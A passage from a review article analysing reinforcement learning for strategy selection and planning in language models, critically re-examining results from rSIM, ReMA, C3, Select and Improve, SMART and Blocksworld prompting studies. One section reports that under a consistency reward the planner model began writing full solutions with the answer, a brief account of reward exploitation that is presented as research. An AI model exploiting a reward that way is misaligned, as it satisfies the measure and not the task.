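The paper's counts of strategies are less reliable. The researchers searched each step for keywords, but the keyword lists overlap, so "analyze" counts as self-reflection, decomposition and deliberative thinking. The tables also show a count of zero for the 70B solver when it works alone, even though the keywords include "simplify" and "check", which are hard to avoid in mathematics.

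The researchers' table has counterexamples to their claim that accuracy rises with the number of strategies. With the prompted 3B planner, the 1B solver used seven strategies per MATH problem and scored 27.4%. With the prompted 70B planner, it used five and scored 33.3%. After joint training with a 1B planner, it used three and scored 57.0%.

Joint training also changed the solver, which makes that last score even harder to interpret. The 2026 version of *rSIM* adds a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains the solver without a planner. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 19.5% on MATH before training, 36.8% after DAPO, and 40.9% after joint training with a 0.5B planner. Ordinary reinforcement learning thus achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Even with a 7B planner, the 0.5B model reaches only 45.2% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, although the paper's summary reports that the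 0.5B model with a planner significantly outperforms the 14B model.

### ReMA and its comparison with a single model

ReMA, a system by Wan and colleagues, starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the planner (or high-level agent), writes a plan, usually in its own words, and the other, the solver (or low-level agent), carries it out. In a version with several rounds, the planner also monitors the solver's work and decides when to finish.

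In the main experiments, Wan and colleagues froze the planner and updated the solver, then froze the solver and updated the planner, and repeated this three to ten times. Before each turn, they used new attempts by the pair to select problems of medium difficulty, typically those solved 20% to 80% of the time. Unlike CoPlanner's filter, this one adjusts as the models improve.

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a wrong answer in any other format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the solver's answers, with a penalty if the plan reveals a final answer.

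Wan and colleagues compared ReMA with two kinds of single-agent reinforcement learning. One trained a model to solve problems step by step, and the other trained it to write a plan and then follow it. All the training used MATH problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, which contains similar problems, and the average on six other mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Untrained | Single model | Single model, plan first | ReMA |
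|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, other tests | 18.3 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | 33.4 | 30.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, other tests | 46.1 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 49.5 |

ReMA has the highest score in five of the six rows. Wan and colleagues conclude that it generalises better to unfamiliar problems, but two very small tests, AIME 2024 with 30 questions and AMC 2023 with 40, strongly affect the averages. For Qwen, ReMA leads the ordinary single model by 3.5 points on the six other tests, which include these two, and almost all of that lead comes from seven AIME and AMC questions. On the four larger tests, the average difference is −1.0 points for Llama 3, +1.3 for Llama 3.1 and +0.1 for Qwen. This is weak evidence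 that separating the planner from the solver helps.

Results on a second task were also mixed. The models judged which of two responses to a request was better, on one test similar to the training data and one that differed from it. ReMA had the highest average score across the two tests with Llama 3.1, but with Qwen it averaged 70.2%, below both single-model methods (71.2% and 72.4%).

### When the roles break down

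The version with several rounds was unstable, and its results depended heavily on the limits set for the number of rounds and the length of each response. With some settings, the models produced long repetitions, or empty responses after a few rounds. With a setting that worked, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average over seven tests rose by about 5 points.

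The reward could also change the roles of the planner and solver. In one experiment, Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the solver's answers agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. The planner began writing detailed solutions, often including the answer, and the solver began checking them. One typical sentence, about going through the solution to ensure correctness, appeared 30 times as often as under the ordinary reward. The planner was then doing most of the solving, so its output was no longer a strategy for the solver to follow.

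Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a related problem with ReMA's ordinary training. The solver often left its steps blank or just summarised what the planner had written. To measure each agent's contribution, they blocked the model's access to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents' steps had a substantial effect before training, but the solver's had much less afterwards.

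The reported MATH500 score fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three questions. The same two figures appear in the Qwen results above, so this may not be independent confirmation. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%.

Part of the cause is how ReMA averages over rounds. In a session with *T* rounds, each round counts for 1/*T* of the session's training signal. If two sessions start from the same point and both end in a right answer, but one takes two rounds and the other takes four, each round has a weight of 1/2 in the short session and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choices that led to the short session more strongly. Early in training, sessions with a passive solver were shorter, so training favored them.

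Zhang and colleagues write that the bias also favours short sessions when the answers are wrong. But under their formula, a short wrong session should receive a larger penalty per round than a long one, which would favour long sessions. The bias towards short sessions should therefore be strongest on problems that the pair usually solves. Removing the division by *T* reduced the passivity but did not eliminate it.

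### A bad plan or a badly executed one

An example from Wan and colleagues shows why it is hard to assign credit when a planner and a solver share a result. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates strictly inside a rectangle that runs from −5 to 5 in one direction and −4 to 4 in the other. Without a planner, the model counted all 99 points, including those on the boundary, and subtracted 40 boundary points to get 59. With a planner, it counted only the interior points and got the correct answer, 9 × 7 = 63.

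The first approach was also sound. The boundary has 36 points, and 99 − 36 is also 63, but the model counted the four corners twice. If a planner had suggested that approach, a reward based on the final answer would have penalized it for the solver's counting error. The penalty would be fair in one sense, because the second approach gives this solver fewer chances to make a mistake. A plan's value depends on how often the solver succeeds with it, so measuring it takes more than one attempt.

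ReMA's planner reward partly addresses this by averaging over the solver's answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a general method, C3, in *The Trace Is the State*. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish several times from each one. The credit for a message is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

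Suppose that the planner for the rectangle problem could write any of three plans, and that the solver tries each plan four times. The numbers of successes here are invented:

| Plan | Successes | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all points, subtract the boundary | 2 of 4 | 0.875 | −0.375 |
| Count only the interior | 4 of 4 | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| List the points one by one | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

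Chen and colleagues tested this with two Qwen3 4B models, one to write a plan and the other to write the solution. They obtained reference rankings of the alternatives by continuing 16 times from each one. C3's rankings from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference rankings, close to the 0.73 correlation between two reference rankings. A network trained on the same data to predict the value of each alternative, much like CoPlanner's value network, had a correlation of only 0.29.

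Better credit also improved training. Averaged over five training runs, the pair scored 8.3 points higher on MATH500 when trained with C3 than with MAGRPO, an earlier method that gives every message in a session the same score. rSIM similarly gives all of a planner's choices in a session the same advantage, so more precise credit might improve it too.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates how the result would change without one agent's contribution. Chen and colleagues argue that this measures the value of having any message from that agent, rather than the value of the particular message. Comparing rSIM's planners with a solver working alone has the same limitation.

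Assigning credit precisely takes a lot of compute, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the amount grows with the number of messages and the length of the session. With eight runs per problem and five decisions to evaluate, C3 has fewer than two alternatives per decision on average, too few to compare. rSIM's planner often makes five or more decisions.

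Judging the plan without looking at the answer takes less compute. In *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one language model serves as problem writer, planner, solver and critic. The planner's reward is the average of the critic's score for the plan and a score for the plan's format, so an arithmetic mistake by the solver does not lower the planner's reward. But the critic's optional training rewards only correct format, and nothing teaches it which plans lead to right answers. The planner therefore learns to write plans that the critic rates highly, which is closer to preference fine-tuning than to training on verified answers.

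Peng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 3B's average score on nine tests of mathematics and programming rose from 40.4% to 42.0%. They switched off training for the problem writer, the solver and the critic one at a time, but never for the planner, so the experiment does not show whether training the planner contributed to the gain.

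## Reinforcement learning inside a single model

The planners described so far were separate from the solver, but most language models have to choose an approach and carry it out in the same stretch of text. Training that rewards correct answers can improve either the choice or the execution, and a higher score does not show which one improved. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguished the two by controlling which strategies the model had learned before reinforcement learning began.

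### The arithmetic task

The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where counting returns to 0 after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. The prompt replaces the numbers with labels such as "e10", in a new random order for each problem. The labels make it harder for the model, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, to use arithmetic methods it learned earlier.

An evaluation problem requires finding the result from a starting value, while an inversion problem requires finding the starting value from the result. The table shows one of each, with the labels decoded.

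| Method | Evaluation: start at 7, add 3, add 10, multiply by 4 | Inversion: start at *x*, add 3, add 1, end at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 7 + 3 = 10; 10 + 10 = 9; 9 × 4 = 3 | *x* + 3 + 1 = 3, so *x* + 4 = 3 and *x* = 10 |
| Backward | Call the result *y*. Undoing each step gives 3*y* − 10 − 3 = 7, so 3*y* = 9 and *y* = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2; 2 − 3 = 10 |

(Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 on this clock.)

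Both methods can solve both problems. But in the evaluation problem, the forward method uses only plain numbers, while the backward method has to carry an unknown through every step and then solve an equation. The reverse is true in the inversion problem.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a mixture, with the method chosen at random for each problem. They then trained each version with GRPO, the group-based method that rSIM uses, and rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the percentage of new problems with six to nine steps that each version solved. The last two columns differ in the length of the reinforcement learning problems.

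| Methods taught | Problems | Supervised only | Then RL on 2–5 steps | Then RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Forward | All | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Backward | All | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
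| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |
| Both | All | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

Guessing is right one time in 11, or 9% of the time, so the unsuitable method does hardly better than guessing on problems of this length. The choice of strategy therefore matters far more here than it seemed to in the truth-teller puzzles, where luck could explain much of the oracle's lead.

### Choosing a method and getting better at it

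Reinforcement learning on the longer problems raised the score from 47.0% to 95.7% for the version that could use both methods. Within about 40 training steps, this version stopped choosing a method at random and began matching it to the problem, according to a rule-based classifier. Its accuracy with each method kept rising long after that.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the first change strategy selection and the second strategy improvement, and they consider selection the main source of the gain. We can roughly check this from the table if we assume that the mixed version was as good at each method as the versions that knew only one. Perfect selection without any improvement would have raised its score by 23 points, to about 70%, out of a total gain of 49 points. If improvement had come first, selection would have added about 41 points. Selection therefore accounts for between about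 half and five-sixths of the gain, depending on which change we count first.

The model also learned to choose a strategy that fits the problem, not just a good habit. In further runs, 75% or 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems. The share of forward solutions rose to match, and accuracy was still nearly perfect. With 90% evaluation problems, a model that always worked forwards would have scored about 90%, so even the small remaining reward was enough to teach the model when to switch. CoPlanner's results could not show whether a choice fit the problem or was only a habit.

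This match between problems and methods may also explain why some kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking to correct a mistake, become more common during reinforcement learning. If many training problems call for backtracking, a model that learns to backtrack on those problems will do it more often overall.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to select a suitable method only if the model could already use that method. The forward-only version solved 10.7% of inversion problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it. It never worked backwards, so reinforcement learning had no backward solutions to reward. The backward-only version improved from 24.5% to 50.8% overall, but all of the gain came from inversion problems.

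Getting better at a single method required harder problems in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Reinforcement learning on problems with two to five steps made both single-method versions slightly worse at longer ones, probably because they already solved nearly all the short problems that suited their method. When all attempts in a group are right, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The mixed version still learned from the short problems to select a method. It then solved 91.5% of evaluation problems and 32.2% of inversion problems, close to the scores of the single-method version suited to each type after the same training.

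The results were similar with arithmetic modulo 13 and with problems of up to 15 steps, but they were more sensitive to the training settings. With a learning rate five times as high, the mixed version's average reward ended between 51% and 54% in three of four settings. This is roughly what a model with only one method achieves, so the model may have ended up using a single method for every problem in those runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning made a model converge on one strategy or answer format.

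### Combining known skills

Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several short problems together so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five problems if the supervised data included chains of two. It did not improve accuracy if the data included only separate problems, even though the model could solve the problems individually.

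Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reporting that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the conflict without resolving it. The two experiments used different tasks, and the outcome may depend on whether the untrained model ever solves a combined problem by chance, since otherwise there is no correct answer to reward.

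### An earlier attempt with three strategies

Liu, Shridhar and colleagues had already tried to teach a single model to choose its strategy in *SMART* (Liu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024). Their model could solve a school mathematics problem step by step, split it into smaller questions, or write a program. Training went through several cycles:

1. The model picks a strategy and tries the problem.
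2. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with a different strategy.
3. If a later strategy succeeds, the training data records it as though the model had chosen it first.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the successful attempts and start the next cycle.

The method is described as reinforcement learning, but it only trains the model to imitate successful attempts, much like the first stage of CoPlanner's training. Failed attempts affect the result only by prompting a retry.

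On the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, Gemma 7B scored 40.4% with its best fixed strategy before training and 55.6% after five cycles of training. Mistral 7B improved from 56.9% to 67.9%, and Qwen2 7B from 81.9% to 85.4%. Much of the improvement came from better execution. When Liu and colleagues made the trained Gemma model always reason step by step, it still scored 49.7%. The freedom to choose a strategy therefore added about 6 of the 15 points, a difference of three to four standard errors.

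Even those 6 points may partly reflect a habit of writing programs whatever the problem. Gemma did best with programs on GSM8K before training, and it chose them more and more often as training went on. Requiring the trained model to always write a program would show how much its choices depended on the problem, but Liu and colleagues compared it only with step-by-step reasoning. Their tests on two other collections provide some indirect evidence that the choices did depend on the problem. Before training, Gemma scored 14 points lower on these with programs than step by step, but the trained model, when free to choose, beat both by at least 2.6 points. That would be unlikely if it had only learned to write programs for everything, unless its programs had also become much better.

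Their main example resembles CoPlanner's puzzle about counterfeit goods. Brian has 20 video games and loses five. Bobby has five fewer than three times what Brian has left. The model first wrote a program that did not subtract the lost games before multiplying by three. Its second attempt, in words, gave the correct answer of 40. After training, the model used words on its first attempt. But a program could have solved this problem just as easily, so the fault was in how the model wrote the program.

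### Strategies that a model has but rarely uses

A model may be able to use a suitable strategy and still almost never try it on a given problem. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) looked for such strategies in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers grouped solutions by the model's internal activity while it processed them, then merged groups that followed the same general procedure, which gave seven candidate strategies.

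They then asked the model to use each strategy and checked whether its new solutions moved towards the matching group. Five strategies passed: working in steps, setting up equations, applying a known formula, reasoning backwards from the answer, and considering what would happen if a condition changed. Instructions of the same length that named no strategy had almost no effect, so this check tests instruction-following better than counting keywords does.

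Without instructions, the model mostly used the same strategy across its attempts at any one problem. Cui and colleagues found that when every initial attempt had failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than continuing as before. But they identified the best alternative for each problem from the results of those further attempts, so, as with oracle selection, some of the advantage must be luck.

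Their training method avoids this weakness because it has to find useful strategies during training. For each problem, the model makes two attempts without instructions and two with each of the five strategies. The method then assigns about ten more attempts per problem to the combinations of problem and prompt most likely to produce both successes and failures, because GRPO can learn only from a mix of the two. When an attempt with a named strategy succeeds, training also makes that solution more likely when the prompt names no strategy. Following a strategy on request therefore helps the model learn to choose it on its own.

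Cui and colleagues tested the trained 7B models on new problems that the original model had failed 16 times. Their method solved 26% of these, compared with 17% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of training attempts. Replacing the five strategies with generic instructions, such as "planning" or "Socratic reasoning", gave 19%. In 73% of the problems that their method solved, the first correct solution used a strategy other than the original model's usual one. The trained model received no instructions in this test, so the result is fairly direct evidence that its choices had changed.

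The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. The 7B model averaged 33.9% on mathematics tests before training, 34.6% after GRPO and 36.9% after the new method. GRPO barely helped this model, so it was not a strong baseline here. The new method beat GRPO by 0.9 points on the 3B model and 1.7 points on the 1.5B model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also changed how the model responded to named strategies. The model began to use some of them without being asked. For others, the instruction gradually stopped affecting the model's behaviour, even though the model had not started using the strategy by itself. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues also kept rewarding successful attempts under the named strategies.

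One of their two detailed examples is not really about strategy. It concerns a triangle with sides of 5, 5 and 6, and the point equally far from all three corners. The failed solution used coordinates and gave one side a slope of −4/3 instead of 4/3. With that sign and the later arithmetic mistakes corrected, the same approach gives the correct answer. The other example is more convincing. Two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The failed solution stated that two odd numbers also have an even sum, but counted only the case in which both people pick 2. The successful one listed both cases and got 26 out of 36.

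### Planning phrases during training

If reinforcement learning improves a model's strategies, the change should appear at the points where a solution takes a direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find those points by looking for phrases that appear in many different solutions, such as "let's try a different approach":

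1. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions.
2. They grouped phrases with similar meanings.
3. They counted how many solutions contained at least one phrase from each group, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

Every token in one of these phrases counts as planning, and all other tokens count as execution. Wang, Xu and colleagues tracked both kinds during reinforcement learning in eight models, some of which also process images.

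Several models quickly became more confident in execution, meaning calculations and other routine steps. Their planning phrases then became more varied, while accuracy and solution length rose. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the phrases' frequencies, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each phrase's share of the total. Four phrases used equally often give an entropy of 2. If one makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the entropy is about 1.4.

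Not every model followed this order. In stronger models, the first phase was short or absent, probably because they could already carry out the steps reliably. Llama 3.1 8B never reached the second phase, and its performance leveled off and then declined.

A model could use more varied phrases, such as "alternatively", without picking better strategies, so the researchers also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in failed solutions. Planning mistakes declined faster than other mistakes. This supports their account, but the result depends on GPT-4o's ability to tell a bad plan from a badly executed one.

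They also changed GRPO to put more weight on planning. Each planning token's advantage *A* becomes *A* + 0.2|*A*|, so an advantage of 1 becomes 1.2 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.8. This rewards planning phrases more for right answers and penalizes them less for wrong ones. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the modified method beat ordinary GRPO on all six mathematics tests, by 2.3 to 6.1 points. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it did slightly better on four tests and slightly worse on two. The change makes planning phrases more frequent whether or not they help, so some of the increase in variety would be expected even if the phrases were no use. Giving the same boost to random tokens would show whether the phrases themselves matter.

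### Replacing a few tokens

A more direct test is to change individual tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, write solutions while an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model also predicted each token. Where the two models' predictions differed unusually strongly, the larger model wrote one token and the small model continued from there.

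The small model averaged 13.0% on six mathematics tests. Replacing about 4% of its tokens raised this to 29.1%, and replacing 13% raised it to 52.4%. The reasoning version of the small model scored 43.4%, and the 8B model scored 78.1%. The positions of the replaced tokens mattered, because replacing 25% of the tokens at random gave only 26.4%, and replacing the first 25% gave 25.7%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that base models fail mainly at early planning decisions. They identify planning tokens with a list of keywords that includes "first", "therefore", "assume", "check", "but" and "wait". They count numbers, mathematical symbols and single-letter variables as execution, and leave out all other words. Among the tokens they classified, planning made up 1.9% of the small model's ordinary tokens and 33.3% of the replaced ones. The other two-thirds of the replaced tokens were numbers and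 symbols. Since the larger model is also better at calculation, some of the gain probably comes from correct arithmetic.

Both ways of finding planning tokens also detect the language of planning better than the choice of a plan, so they can produce false positives and false negatives. "So" is on both lists, but in "so 8 + 5 = 13" it introduces a calculation. In the puzzle about three truth-tellers and liars, a solution might begin with "A and C are the same type". Its strategy is to start from C's claim, but the sentence contains none of the keywords. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses planning of this kind.

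The experiment also does not isolate the effect of training, because the replacement tokens came from a model 13 times as large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with the same model after reinforcement learning. The table shows what percentage of 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, each version solved in one attempt.

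| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7 |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The base and trained models' top-choice tokens differed at only about 4% of positions. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at those positions recovered 90% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. This fits the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that a base model can take many of the right steps if it is told when to take them. A few tokens can still have a large effect, because they influence everything the model writes afterward. The solutions with replaced tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

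About a third of the gain came from the single word "Alright", with which the trained model usually begins. This cannot be strategy selection, because the word is the same for every problem. It probably cues a careful, exploratory style of writing that the base model had seen in pretraining. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even stronger effect, with fixing the first two tokens bringing a base model close to its trained counterpart. In the AIME experiment, however, the later tokens contributed more than the opening did, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit. Those later choices depend on the problem and on the solution so far, so some of their benefit could come from strategy selection. How much is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues did not label the strategies.

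### Selecting old abilities or adding new ones

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Researchers usually study it with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on verifiable rewards do better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models catch up or overtake them with many. If so, this training only makes models more likely to produce solutions that the base models could already find.

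For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the rate from 1% to 60% makes the model far more useful but adds little to its score with 256 attempts. If training also lowers the rate on another problem from 1% to zero, that drop reduces the score with 256 attempts but barely changes the score with one.

Such a result is compatible with better strategy selection. A model that finds the right approach once in a hundred attempts can use that approach but does not choose it well. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether reinforcement learning can add new strategies, and less about whether it can improve the choice among those the model already has.

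Several recent results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. However, these problems were fairly easy, and the paper also found that accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. It interprets this gain as a modest real improvement in reasoning.

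*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, because on a test with 30 problems the drop would be only one problem.

The AIME experiment gives better evidence that training can make a model's attempts too similar. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems, while the base model with replaced tokens solved 67.5%. The two were about equally accurate with one attempt, so the base model's variety helped when it had many attempts.

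Mingjie Liu and colleagues, however, argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training lets a model solve problems its base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. It is hard to tell whether such a solution is new in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows everything in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

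In this language, fixed rules let the model replace a string of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Its pretraining contained only single steps like these. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the steps. The model could not solve the harder problems within that limit by taking one step at a time.

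The trained model learned to combine steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts became more common than single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model reused many of them on later problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. The trained model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

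Imitating successful attempts, as SMART does, worked less well. It improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, which the model then learns to copy. GRPO also trains the model on failed attempts. For example, if two of eight attempts succeed, the same invalid step might appear in one success and five failures. GRPO would make that step less likely because it appears in 83% of the failures but only 50% of the successes.

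Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Some of the shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that training had never required. Whether these shortcuts count as new strategies depends partly on the definition, since every valid one is equivalent to a series of steps the model already knew. But a user who can now get an answer they never could before would have good reason to call this a new ability.

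This result seems to conflict with the failure to learn composition in *Select and Improve*. One difference is that 60% of the training problems in the artificial language were short enough to solve with single steps, so the model received rewards from the start and could discover shortcuts. By contrast, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave their model only chains of three to five problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the limits of standard training to problems on which every attempt fails.

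*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. On problems a base model already solves fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes it select its successful approaches more reliably. New behaviour is more likely to appear on problems the model solves only rarely.

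## Planning problems with checkable answers, from early models to 2026

Researchers can train a small model in several ways and compare the results, but they can rarely afford to do this with the largest models. The main evidence about those models is how they score on difficult tests. Formal planning problems make good tests because a program can check every step of an answer, and researchers can generate new problems of any size.

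### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is the standard example. Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, using a hand that holds one block at a time.

A state is a list of the facts that are currently true, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which change the list. To pick up a block from the table, for example, the hand must be empty and nothing may be on top of the block. Afterwards, the hand holds the block. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal:

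| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | The hand holds C, and nothing is on A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Put B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Put A on B | A is on B and B is on C |

A program called a validator goes through the plan in order. It checks each action's preconditions and updates the state, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. It would reject a plan that started by picking up A, because C is on top of it. Any valid plan passes, even an unusual one, but blind guesses almost never do.

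The six steps are a plan, and a strategy is a way of finding one. One strategy is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, which gives the plan above. Another is to achieve one part of the goal at a time, which can go wrong here. Once C is out of the way, putting A on B achieves half the goal, but A must then come off again before B can move onto C.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Specialised programs called classical planners solve them by searching through possible sequences of actions.

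### Worked examples with and without a strategy

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting can teach a model a procedure for Blocksworld. One test used 261 very easy problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order. The stacks had up to 20 blocks, while those in the worked examples had two or three.

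The table shows the percentage of these problems that three models solved with different prompts. The "legal steps" examples give the state before and after each action and explain why the rules allow that action. The "general strategy" prompt uses the same example problems but explains how to unstack everything and rebuild. The "stacking only" examples all start with every block on the table, like the test problems.

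| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples: legal steps | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples: general strategy | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples: stacking only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that worked examples help only when they closely match the problem. Their results support this, since accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks of blocks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the same procedure works at any height.

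The scores in the table support a somewhat different conclusion. The general strategy did nearly as well as the stacking examples with two of the models and clearly better with Claude 3 Opus. The largest difference, more than five standard errors for each model, is between the examples that explain a strategy and those that only explain the rules. Both prompts use the same example problems, so the explanation of the strategy probably caused this difference. These models could partly follow a simple strategy but rarely found it on their own, much as Wang and colleagues claimed for the smaller models in CoPlanner.

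Stechly and colleagues also tried to rule out mistakes in execution. They gave five models all 118 calculations that combine two single-digit numbers into a single-digit result, and every model got all of them right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up of such calculations, even with worked examples. The researchers infer that the model had not learned the procedure. But a model must also keep track of which part of a long expression comes next, and testing the calculations separately does not measure that.

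Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, responded to pessimism about language models' ability to plan with a different kind of example, which shows a search that reaches dead ends, goes back and tries something else. The examples also repeat the current state of the problem at intervals so that the model does not lose track of it. GPT-4 had solved about 30% of a standard set of Blocksworld problems, compared with 78% for people, and Sel and colleagues report that their method exceeds the human score.

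The quality of the search in the examples hardly mattered. In the number puzzle Game 24, an earlier version of the method solved 71% of the problems when people had written sensible searches for the examples, and 70% when the example searches took random steps before ending with the correct ones. The model seems to have learned from the examples to search, but not where to look first. The prompt still supplies the strategy, as the paper's title indicates.

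### Writing a formal plan and executing it

Chain-of-thought prompting might help a model plan a solution or carry it out. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects on math and logic problems.

One of their problems says that Courtney counted 48 people, but that Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2. Executing it gives 40. Sprague and colleagues compared five ways of getting an answer:

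- The model answers directly.
- The model reasons step by step.
- The model writes a formal plan and then answers directly.
- The model writes a formal plan and then works through it step by step.
- The model writes a formal plan and an external program executes it.

For many models and tests, most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from working through the steps, and only a small part came from writing a plan and then answering directly. An external program usually worked through the steps better than the model did. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore seems to help mainly with execution, which fits the view that it doesn't teach a model to choose a strategy.

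Sprague and colleagues define planning narrowly, as extracting the variables from a question and stating how they are related. Their prompts also showed the model what kind of plan to write, so it never had to choose a strategy, such as elimination or contradiction. They acknowledge that their experiments barely cover problems that require long sequences of actions.

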